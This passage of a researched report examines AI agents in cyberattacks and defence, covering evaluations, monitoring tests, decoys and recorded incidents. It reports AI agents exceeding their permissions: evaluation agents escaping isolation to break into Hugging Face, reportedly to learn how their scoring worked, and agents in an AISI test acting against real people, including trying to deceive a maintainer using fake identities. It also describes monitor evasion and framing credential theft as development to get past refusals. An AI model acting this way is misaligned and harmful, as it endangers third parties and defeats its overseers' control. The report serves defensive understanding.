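In Mosk's comparison, by contrast, the large firms in Glasswing fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, despite having far more of them. Both results can be right, because those firms pay engineers to repair their own products, while an open-source maintainer may have only an evening a week. Anthropic gave the same reason why companies using its scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, far more than maintainers had patched in the open-source scan. But large firms also build their products on open-source code, so slow repairs there leave them exposed too.

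Anthropic has since said that it will move its support from finding vulnerabilities towards disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches deployed. For reports from January 2027, it will also give software makers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that the old deadline assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, and that Anthropic believes neither is still true. Rediscovery matters a lot in the flaw-count model, since a repair hurts attackers most when they would have found the same flaw. If Anthropic is right, waiting has become more dangerous and fixing more useful. But a shorter deadline doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to work on fixes, and if they miss it, the flaw will be made public before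 it is patched.

Users still have to install each patch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines "patched upstream" as a patch that has landed after the report, so the 629 does not measure how many machines still run the old version. In the earlier Irregular tests, GPT-5.6 Sol showed how an attacker could use that delay. Its task was to escape from a sandboxed program. In the program's public code, it noticed a repair that a developer had added 55 minutes before the test began, and it worked out which weakness the repair closed. It had a working attack five hours after the repair was added. The new version of the program came out four days later.

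If Tilbrook Seeds had been using that program, its contractor could not have installed the update before the fourth day, and might have waited up to seven more days for his next visit. The firm would have been exposed for up to eleven days, and a working attack could have existed for all but the first five hours of that time. A better search for flaws would not have helped, because someone had already found this one and written the repair. Publishing the repair and the finished update together would have removed the first four days of exposure, and automatic updates would have removed most of the rest.

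## Tests of whether defenders notice an automated attacker

During those eleven days, Tilbrook would depend on somebody noticing the intruder. Testers have measured how well AI agents break in far more than how well they avoid detection. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC said the Zero Energy result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, though the result doesn't show that a model couldn't.

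### Evasion scores that hardly moved

Irregular's September 2026 tests included 22 short tasks in three groups. Average success rose from 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra on simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, and from 51% to 52% on evasion.

Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. Since it never failed in the other two groups, the two tasks it never solved must have tested evasion. Irregular did not publish the number of evasion tasks. If there were six, Astra could have scored the same 52% by failing two every time and solving the other four 78% of the time. The score therefore fits either a model that evades some defences well and others not at all, or one that succeeds about half the time against all of them.

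Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges on real products as Sol did, but almost none of that improvement carried over to evasion. One plausible reason is that developers can automatically check whether an attack worked, but can't easily check whether a competent defender would have noticed it. That would make evasion harder, but not impossible, to train.

*StealthBench* (2026) found a similar weakness. It collected mistakes that attacking agents had made in earlier security research, such as leaking credentials, damaging systems or making needless noise, then tested eight models on 14 scenarios. The agents kept making such mistakes even when instructed to be careful. The three AI models that judged the agents' conduct agreed about leaked credentials but differed over noise, which is unsurprising because how much noise is too much depends on who is watching. A test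 with a real detector would settle that question better than a panel of models.

Clumsiness doesn't always hinder an attacker much. Britain's NCSC has warned that automated attacks can overwhelm organisations through their volume, intensity and duration, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

### What AISI's own monitoring caught

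In 2026 AISI twice had the chance to see how well its security monitoring worked against AI agents. The first was a planned test. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks in which staff used several leading models to attack a copy of the institute's research platform, which runs on a commercial cloud service. The copy had the same detection systems as the live platform but no real data. AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine. One model found a five-step route to other users' work and data for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

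Of the two monitoring products running, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. The more advanced one, which scans the cloud set-up and keeps a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected traffic. AISI did not report what share the advanced product caught, or whether the flagged actions included any of the five steps that worked. The second omission matters because failed attempts are conspicuous, but when a faulty setting gives a user too many rights, using those rights can look like ordinary work.

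AISI also had a model read the platform's source code. This method produced the most reports of serious flaws, but experienced engineers judged many of them minor or impossible to exploit. An attacker who has the code could do this undetected, because it involves no contact with the running system, but would still have to test the reported flaws on the real network.

The second occasion was an accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which AISI ran cyber range tasks 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the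 maintainer of a public open-source project into accepting malicious code.

The unsanctioned activity ran from 25 July to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The activity had gone unnoticed for more than two days, long enough for three runs of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length on Zero Energy.

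AISI attributes the delay to its monitoring, which looked for unusual traffic in general and was not built to watch an evaluation as it ran. AISI had allowed internet access, so an agent contacting a public website was not unusual, but one using Tor was. Tor hides the sender from the destination, but it can make the traffic stand out on the network it leaves.

People outside AISI stopped the worst of the attempts. The project's maintainer rejected the proposed change as malicious, despite pressure from fake identities the agent had created. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. Both were careful with code from a stranger, so neither needed AISI's logs or a fast response. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

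The episode was not a fair test of stealth, because nobody had told the agents to hide from AISI, and the institute is not certain that they always understood they were acting on the real internet. AISI may also have missed similar behaviour in past evaluations, which it is now auditing. It is building monitoring that can block an action during a run. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, concluded from this and other recent incidents that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

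### AI attackers against AI defenders

Two experiments from 2026 include both a defender, which ordinary cyber ranges lack, and the defender's response, which monitoring tests don't cover. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without an AI defender. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work.

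The two most realistic networks were an imitation technology company with about 20 machines and a military exercise with about 15. The defender had administrators' passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start. The attacker started with only a few addresses.

| Network | Defender | Machines taken over | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | none | 11 of 13 found | 4 hours 11 minutes |
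| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Military | none | all | about 48 hours over several sessions |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 hours 53 minutes |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 hours 39 minutes |

On the military network, the Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and had shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker took every machine when the network was undefended and none when it was defended, but this overstates the defender's effect because the undefended attack had about 48 hours and the defended one had under seven. A fairer comparison is with the first undefended session, which lasted a little over four hours and in which the attacker took only three machines.

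On the company network, the Opus defender changed the staff's passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system, found the new passwords in its records and took control of the domain. The Opus defender took two hours to notice the attacker, while the alias2-mini defender took about 20 minutes. The alias2-mini defender then spent much of its effort in the wrong places and, four hours in, locked itself out of its own machine.

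Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two simpler networks, on which the attacker had an hour to collect hidden pieces of text. Without a defender, it collected 6 of 6 on one network and 20 of 30 on the other. A defender on one machine helped little, because the attacker went through a neighbouring machine with the same flaw. A single defender with administrator's rights everywhere cut both totals to zero, at a model cost of $1.31 to $6.41.

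On the larger of the two, the defender won by blocking traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. Tilbrook could stop an attacker the same way by disconnecting its web shop. Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC has said more generally that defenders can't let AI act as freely as attackers can, because they risk breaking the systems they protect. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he recommends starting with the lowest-risk actions, many of which amount to advising a person. An experiment that doesn't penalise the defender for outages will overstate how well automatic defence would work in a business.

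In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) did 20 more runs on the company and military networks and measured how long detection took. Opus 4.6 attacked again, this time imitating one of five known state-linked hacking groups.

| Network and defender | Runs in which the defender noticed | Time to notice | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, Opus 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 21 minutes to 2 hours | 2 to 8 |
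| Company, alias2-mini | 3 of 5 | 8 minutes to 2 hours | 6 to 12 |
| Military, Opus 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 10 to 90 minutes | 0 |
| Military, alias2-mini | 1 of 5, with 3 not measured | 16 minutes | 0 to 2 |

The defender noticed the attacker in 13 runs, after a median of 30 minutes. According to the paper's text, the defender never noticed in three runs, but the paper's table lists four.

Whether the defender noticed the attack had little to do with the outcome. In the run with the fastest detection, at eight minutes, the attacker still took all twelve machines. In another run, the defender noticed nothing and lost the whole network in 84 minutes. On the military network, an undetected attacker made no progress despite more than 80,000 password guesses.

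These tests qualify the earlier calculation of the chance per hour that a defender stops a run, because noticing an attack did not always stop it. The defenders on the company network noticed seven in ten attacks within about two hours. That corresponds to a 45% chance per hour, more than twice the highest rate in the earlier table. If they had stopped each attack as soon as they noticed it, few long attacks would have survived. But the attackers took over at least two machines every time, and the decisive moves came within the first two or three hours. A defender has to notice the intruder, understand what it is doing and cut it off, and only the noticing was quick.

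Balassone and colleagues conclude that the layout of the network decided the outcome, and that changing the factory passwords on security tools was the most useful thing a defender did. Eight of the ten company runs directly support the second conclusion. In those runs, attackers used such passwords to take over the defenders' management software, and commands sent through it then looked like an administrator's. The first conclusion is too strong for a comparison of two networks that differed in more than layout. The military network also had strong passwords and limits on repeated guesses, which the earlier paper had credited for alias2-mini's success there.

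The attackers were also easy to detect. They set off alerts mainly by scanning and guessing passwords, and none encrypted its command traffic or tried to remove its traces, although several of the groups they were imitating are known for such precautions. All 20 runs opened with the same few techniques, whichever group the agent was imitating. That makes it harder to tell who is behind an attack, which is the paper's main concern, but easier to recognise that one has begun. Defenders may lose both advantages if attackers use a different model or instruct it to avoid detection, possibilities that Balassone and colleagues leave to future work.

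Other research separates attack from defence or simplifies the contest. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) runs a simulated attacker against five cooperating defence agents over 200 episodes, and measures how far the attacker gets but not how long it goes unnoticed. Companies' own figures also cover attack and defence separately. eWeek's *OpenAI Astra vs. CrowdStrike SafeMind* notes that OpenAI tested Astra mainly on building exploits, while the security company CrowdStrike reported detection and repair results for its SafeMind product.

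### Decoys and false credentials

A decoy largely avoids the base-rate problem, because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. The contractor could create an account that no employee uses and leave its password in a file on the file server. Anyone who logs in with it has been searching files for passwords. Almost all false alarms would come from curious staff.

Honeypots, or decoy machines, work the same way inside a network. Suppose Tilbrook adds five to its 45 real machines. An intruder on the clerk's laptop who contacts 30 other machines at random has a 99% chance of touching at least one decoy. The chance falls to 70% for ten machines and 28% for three. Decoys are therefore far more likely to catch an agent that explores widely than an intruder who already knows where to go.

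Decoy servers are hard to make convincing. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Bridges and Mitchell (2025), describes a long-standing conflict between realism and safety. A program that imitates a server's replies is safe but easy to recognise, while a real server is convincing but may give the intruder another machine to attack from. A language model could help by improvising the replies of a server that doesn't exist.

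Controlled trials support the use of deception against human attackers. *Rouxii* (2026) cites a reduction of about 22% in an attacker's chance of identifying a real security weakness. It cautions that the figure may not apply to AI agents, because they differ from the people in those trials. An agent doesn't get discouraged, but it may accept a false reply that would make a person suspicious.

Several groups are now designing decoys specifically for AI attackers. The decoy in *AgentTrap* (2026) changes its replies as the agent changes its plan, to keep the agent busy for many steps. *AgentTrap* tested eight attacking agents on a web application that contained both a real flaw and the decoy, and compared the adaptive decoy with fixed decoys and with no defence. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) aims to lure the attacker into an isolated copy where it can do no harm.

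Attackers can in turn adapt to decoys. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent with a limited budget that meets a mixture of real machines and decoys, and has to decide whether to continue with a target that looks suspicious. The paper found that agents guided by a honeypot detector could use their budgets effectively and still compromise real machines.

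Invented figures can show how much recognising decoys helps an attacker. Suppose a network has ten real machines and ten decoys, and a full attack on any of them costs $100. An agent that can't tell them apart spends $2,000 to attack all the real ones, or $200 each. If it recognises eight of the decoys after spending $10 on each, the total falls to $1,280, or $128 per real machine. That is still 28% more than the $100 it would spend without decoys, and it has probably triggered an alarm. An agent that avoids suspicious machines will also sometimes avoid a real one, so a server that looks a little like a honeypot may be safer.

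### Attackers that their targets can manipulate

An attacking agent acts on whatever its target sends back, so the target's owner can try to mislead it. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) tested how far a target's owner could mislead such agents. They examined twelve popular open-source attack tools with seven language models, acting as someone who controls the target and knows nothing about the operator.

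The researchers could almost always get the agent to run code of their choosing on its own side, even with leading models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They used misleading context instead of openly planted instructions, so a filter that looks for such instructions would not be enough to stop the attack. In ten of the twelve cases they could then take over the operator's own computer. Three of those ten tools ran the agent without an isolated environment. Another of the ten findings concerns CAI, the framework on which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues built their attacker, so a defender in those contests might in principle have struck back through it.

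The researchers have released a defensive system called BlackSea, which uses the same kind of deception to protect a machine from AI attackers. A company could use such a system to waste an agent's time or make it reveal itself. But taking over the attacker's computer would itself be an intrusion, which is illegal in many countries, and the computer may be one the attacker hijacked from an innocent person.

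The advantage may also be temporary. Pasquini and colleagues tested the tools mostly in their default form, and they describe a safer design that treats the model as untrustworthy and confines its actions. A careful criminal group could adopt that design as easily as a legitimate tester. It would keep a misled agent from exposing its operator, but it wouldn't stop decoys from misleading the agent and wasting the attacker's time and money.

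### A contest with people on duty

No published experiment has tested a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra against a staffed security operations team. Zero Energy would be a good place to run one, once AISI had repaired the router there and found a way to turn the missing Windows protections back on. Simulated staff would have to log in late, forget passwords and download odd files, so that the analysts faced realistic false alarms. The experimenters should tell the attacker that discovery ends the run. They should not tell the analysts which days the attacks happen, since people who expect an intruder look harder.

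The testers would record when the first alert appeared, when somebody acted on it, what the intruder had access to by then, and how much ordinary work the response interrupted. Some shifts could use AI to sort the alerts, and others could add decoys. Skilled human attackers should face the same team, so that the testers can tell whether a model avoids detection better than a person does.

Distinguishing an 80% detection rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence takes about 40 runs under each set of conditions. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time per run, 40 runs would cost about $6,700 in tokens and require 616 hours of monitoring, or more than fifteen working weeks for each analyst position. The analysts' salaries would therefore cost far more than the tokens.

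## Recorded attacks on real networks

Nobody has published such a contest, but AI agents have already attacked real companies with security teams. The accounts come from AI developers, security firms and governments, which choose what to publish, and many cases have only one organisation as their source. The reliability of a claim depends on what that organisation could observe.

### A spying campaign that Claude largely carried out

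In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations at once. The company disclosed the campaign that November and labelled the group GTG-1002. TheBlaze, quoting Anthropic's report, says the company assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese-sponsored, and that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

The attackers used Claude Code, which lets the model write and run programs, and connected it to freely available security-testing tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of a year of misuse, describes the attack on one victim. Claude surveyed dozens of internet-facing services, then used a flaw in a public web server to pass requests through to internal cloud systems. It collected keys and tokens stored there and used them to move between machines. When it met systems the operators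 hadn't anticipated, it changed its approach. It then gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, and a person directed the download.

Tilbrook could be attacked by the same route, through its web shop. Filters inside the network would block much of that route, and keys that expire quickly would be less useful to a thief.

The 80–90% figure is Claude's share of the labour. People still chose the targets, and Guru and colleagues think the operator kept control of the steps that mattered most. But if all the steps would take a person equally long, a team that does only 10–20% of them can attack five to ten times as many organisations as one that does them all. According to Anthropic's November report, Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

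Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring its own customers and closed the accounts involved. It could see the instructions its model received and the commands the model ran, so its report is strong evidence of what the AI did. Outsiders can't easily check the attribution to China, because Anthropic didn't publish the network addresses or file signatures that other firms could have looked for in their own logs.

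### OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face

The best-documented intrusion by AI agents came from an OpenAI cyber evaluation, not from criminals. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download. People online traced the escape to a proxy for installing software.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR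 judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

OpenAI's isolation of the agents failed. Its staff did not move to contain them until nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, although the agents had posted an average of nearly 60 messages and files each. Hugging Face had made the intrusion public within five days of its start. As in AISI's accident two weeks later, the people affected did part of what the operator's monitoring should have done.

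Cynet, a security company, probably describes the same intrusion in its *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations*, since the agent in that review ran more than 17,000 actions in one weekend and 11 July was a Saturday. That is about six actions a minute for 48 hours. No employee could keep up that rate, and monitoring software can look for it. Cynet argues that a defender gains little from asking whether such an agent is an attacker or a runaway experiment, because the weakness that let it in exists in both cases.

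Britain's AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that in each of the summer's incidents people had set the task and the agent alone had decided how to do it. Three Anthropic models also breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

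The Hugging Face case is the clearest evidence that AI agents can break into a working company without a person directing them. It is less clear that criminals could copy it, because of the expense. GPT-6 Astra cost about $10 an hour on Zero Energy, and at that rate running 700 agents for three days would cost about $500,000.

### From software update to break-in

Google reported more serious AI use by attackers between February and May 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI to speed up reconnaissance, deception and malware development. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google says that discovering the exploit may have prevented this.

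The November report described a server left open to the internet that hosted exploit_agent, a framework that connects to several language models. Kumari explains in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the framework compares a program's code before and after a security update, finds the flaw the update fixed, then writes an exploit and launches it without human approval. GPT-5.6 Sol had done much the same in Irregular's laboratory.

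Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports Google's view that AI is better suited to finding flaws from software updates than to hunting for zero-days, because an update narrows the search to the lines that changed, while a zero-day hunt may have to cover a whole program.

The server also held stolen data and scripts for exploring a network after a break-in. Its records suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee says in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first example her team had identified of attackers using language models for every step from finding a flaw to gaining unauthorised access.

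NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not disclose how many organisations the framework affected, or establish that one of its exploits led to the stolen data. The framework's operator could have stolen the data by hand and stored it on the same server. Because Google had the files, there is strong evidence that the framework could attack without supervision, but much weaker evidence of how often it succeeded.

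Google also cited a campaign in August against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Researchers had built working exploits within a day of two flaws being disclosed. Attackers then used AI to help build exploits, choose targets and attack hundreds of organisations. One attacker went from a foothold to control of the victim's domain within minutes. That is far quicker than any run on Zero Energy, probably because many offices resemble Tilbrook, where one directory server controls everything.

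According to Kumari, Google counted an average of eight zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and eleven in 2026, with 22 in August. The counts don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and one high month is weak evidence of a trend. The increase also seems to conflict with Mosk's finding that the number of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms didn't change, though attackers may have turned to other firms' software.

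In early July, SecurityWeek quoted Britain's NCSC as having "not yet seen" a fully autonomous attack covering every stage. Later that month, the security company Sysdig described an intrusion called JADEPUFFER, in which it says an agent ran a ransomware attack from entry to extortion with no human commands in between. Fidelis Security reports that the agent recovered from one failed login in 31 seconds and used no new techniques. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) notes that the claim rests on a single vendor's report. The intrusion is the closest recorded case to a complete criminal attack by an agent, but it needs independent confirmation.

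### Attacks on stolen AI access

Attackers also have to pay for the models they use, or get someone else to pay. In October 2026 the security company Symantec reported on an agent built to run on other people's AI accounts and servers. Symantec's researchers had set up a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that they captured the agent's full instructions that summer.

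The instructions covered about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet, stealing databases and credentials, and managing botnets. They let the agent take up to 100,000 actions without human approval and described credential theft as ordinary software development to get past a model's refusals. A separate request contained a script to install and hide a cryptocurrency miner.

The 100,000 is a limit in the instructions, not a count of what the agent did. The honeypot didn't run the attacker's tools, so the capture shows only what somebody had designed and tried to start. It gives no evidence that the agent ever succeeded against a real victim. The honeypot also recorded over 127,000 requests, but that figure covers all its visitors.

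There is better evidence that thieves obtain AI access. Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, investigated cases in finance, retail, transport and technology in 2026. Kumari reports that unauthorised use ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and that total losses reached $1 million in some cases. A hundred thousand dollars would pay for about 595 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. A thief with such an account avoids the delays of running a large model on hijacked home computers, but the agent still has to get round the provider's safeguards.

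An owner can cap spending on an AI account, just as a login page limits guesses. If Tilbrook had an account with a cap of $50 a day, a thief with the key could spend no more than that each day, however capable the thief's agent was.

### A year of misuse at one company

Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted 13,873 recorded actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches.

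| What the account holder used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malicious software | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing defences | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack or hiding their tools. Few used the model to move through a network, the skill that AISI's ranges mainly test. Attackers had therefore barely begun to use this ability by March 2026, at least through Claude.

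Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the user's apparent intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely harm. The share of accounts scored medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. If each half had about the same number of accounts, a rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the score is Anthropic's own, and Claude graded part of it. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The shift towards work inside networks was smaller. Recorded attempts to list a victim's user accounts rose by 8.9%, while requests to develop tools fell by 12%.

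GTG-1002 had the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues conclude that it was dangerous because the software around the model let the agent continue from one stage to the next. Defenders who judge intruders by the number or novelty of their techniques could therefore underestimate one like GTG-1002.

The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught using Claude. Anyone worried about a ban could use an open-weight model or a stolen account, so the study probably misses the most careful attackers.

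### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On Thursday 26 November 2026 a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution, and payments continued. Two days later, ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reported that the department had confirmed the attack was deliberate.

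Official statements differ in how firmly they link the attack to AI. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer he said the government was "confirming" it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI.

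By 1 December the government had not named a suspect or said which agency had made the assessment. Burnham didn't say whether human hackers had used AI or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself. The department had found no evidence of customer data loss, although some of the affected systems held personal data. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the assessment is not a completed forensic finding.

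Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, since worms and ordinary scripts are fast too. Logs of an intruder reading an unexpected error message and trying a sensible alternative seconds later could be much better evidence, because a fixed script would be unlikely to do that. The government has published no such evidence, so AI involvement is plausible but unproven.

Burnham also told the committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks "in November alone this month than in the previous six months combined", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* repeated the comparison as fact. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown. Without the monthly numbers, the claim is consistent with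 very different patterns of monthly reports. The figures below are invented.

| Reports per month | May | June | July | Aug | Sept | Oct | Total | Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, then a sudden jump | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 61 |
| Doubling every month | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 63 | 64 |
| Very few reports | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first row, something dramatic happened in November. In the second, November continued a pattern that had held since May, and in the third, the difference could be chance. The third is unlikely, because the NCSC had described a "marked rise" since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* six days before Burnham spoke. The agency's statement fits the second row better than the first.

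More attention would also produce more reports. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued an alert about an AI attack tool on 13 November, Google published findings on the 17th, and the NCSC issued a warning on the 24th. By late November, victims had several reasons to describe as AI-assisted an intrusion they would have reported as ordinary in June. The claim is good evidence that reports rose sharply, but it can't show how much attacks increased.

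### Known flaws, at speed

The NCSC attributes much of the rise to frameworks that run a team of AI agents against a target. People built most of these frameworks to test their own security, but attackers adopted them, often with cheap open-weight models or model access from illegal resellers. The FBI's alert concerned ARTEX, which the NCSC considers the most prominent framework at the moment. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October.

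Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch found frameworks like ARTEX on 8,105 machines. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, so the number is not a count of attackers.

The NCSC found that the frameworks mostly use default or leaked credentials, faulty settings and weak interfaces between programs. None of the weaknesses were new. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, similarly described the attacks as fast and large in scale but the flaws as well understood. He called this the "new normal" for background activity on the internet and warned that organisations without strong discipline could be overwhelmed. The security company Sophos (2026) also found that AI was shortening attacks, but it found limited evidence of entirely new types.

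The attackers in these records surpass humans in speed and cost, but not in ingenuity. The tests suggest that the best models can do far more than any recorded criminal attack has shown. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra found a route through Zero Energy that its reviewers had missed, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported models that could break current browsers.

Access probably explains much of the difference. GPT-6 Astra has been available only since September, and with safeguards. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag implies that those of November would at best match the leading models of April to July. Attackers also have little need for original attacks while thousands of organisations leave default passwords unchanged. If this is right, the difference will shrink as better models spread and defenders fix the easy weaknesses.

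Real attacks have been noisy, as they were in tests. The NCSC says the frameworks' activity is easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be designed with more attention to stealth. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* also describes bursts of activity that defenders can spot. The attackers in experiments by Balassone and colleagues were easy to detect too, though that often didn't stop them.

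At Tilbrook, the outside monitoring company would probably notice such an attack. The outcome would depend on whether it could disconnect a machine immediately or had to wait for the contractor. The contractor could do more beforehand by changing default passwords and limiting how often each account can make requests, both of which match NCSC advice.

### What the record leaves out

Defenders can only report the intrusions they notice. Suppose attackers carry out 100 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones, and defenders notice 80 of the noisy ones and 10 of the quiet ones. Noisy intrusions would then make up 89% of those on record, but only half of all intrusions. The finding that AI attacks are easy to detect could therefore be partly due to quiet attacks missing from the record.

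The bias is smaller for ransomware, because the attacker has to contact the victim to get paid, and larger for espionage. Anthropic found GTG-1002 because the spies used its model. If other groups run similar campaigns with models on their own hardware, there may be no record of them.

It is also hard to tell whether an intruder used AI. An early honeypot built to catch AI agents tested each visitor in two ways. It planted instructions that a language model might follow and a person wouldn't, and measured how quickly the visitor replied. Over three months and about 7.6 million interactions, both tests pointed to AI for one visitor, and only the first did for seven others. Most victims run no such tests and have to judge afterwards from speed and behaviour, so they can miss AI use or see it where there was none. A person using AI to write malicious software leaves few signs of the AI on the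 victim's network.

Attribution is weaker still. Google found Russian-language comments in the exploit_agent code, which suggest a Russian-speaking developer or operator but do not identify one, and anyone could have planted them. The FBI says criminals and state-sponsored groups both use ARTEX, so its use in an attack does not help to tell them apart.

Most of the organisations that publish these cases have something to gain from alarm. Sysdig and Symantec sell protection, Google owns Mandiant, and Anthropic sells models to defenders. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to play down the misuse of Claude, so its disclosure of GTG-1002 partly ran against its own interest. According to Hindustan Times, Mandiant wrote in March 2026 that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", which a company that only wanted to frighten customers would have had no reason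 to write.

Governments also have an interest in calling an attack AI-enabled, because it can draw attention away from neglected defences. In January, Whitehall had admitted that its approach to its own cybersecurity had failed. Burnham was also using the attack to argue for international rules on AI. The NCSC's less dramatic account, that attackers are exploiting old weaknesses faster, is more credible partly because it implies that organisations could have prevented most of these attacks.

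ITPro reports that a British bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which should reduce the number that go unreported. But these reports will often come before anyone knows how the intruder worked. To measure AI's part in the attacks, the government would also need to ask, after each investigation, what evidence of AI use the investigators had found.

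## Official assessments and expert forecasts

Britain's NCSC receives reports of attacks that victims never make public. As part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, it can also draw on classified material. Although outsiders can't check that evidence, they can look at how the agency words its judgements and how its earlier forecasts turned out.

### The NCSC's assessment to 2028

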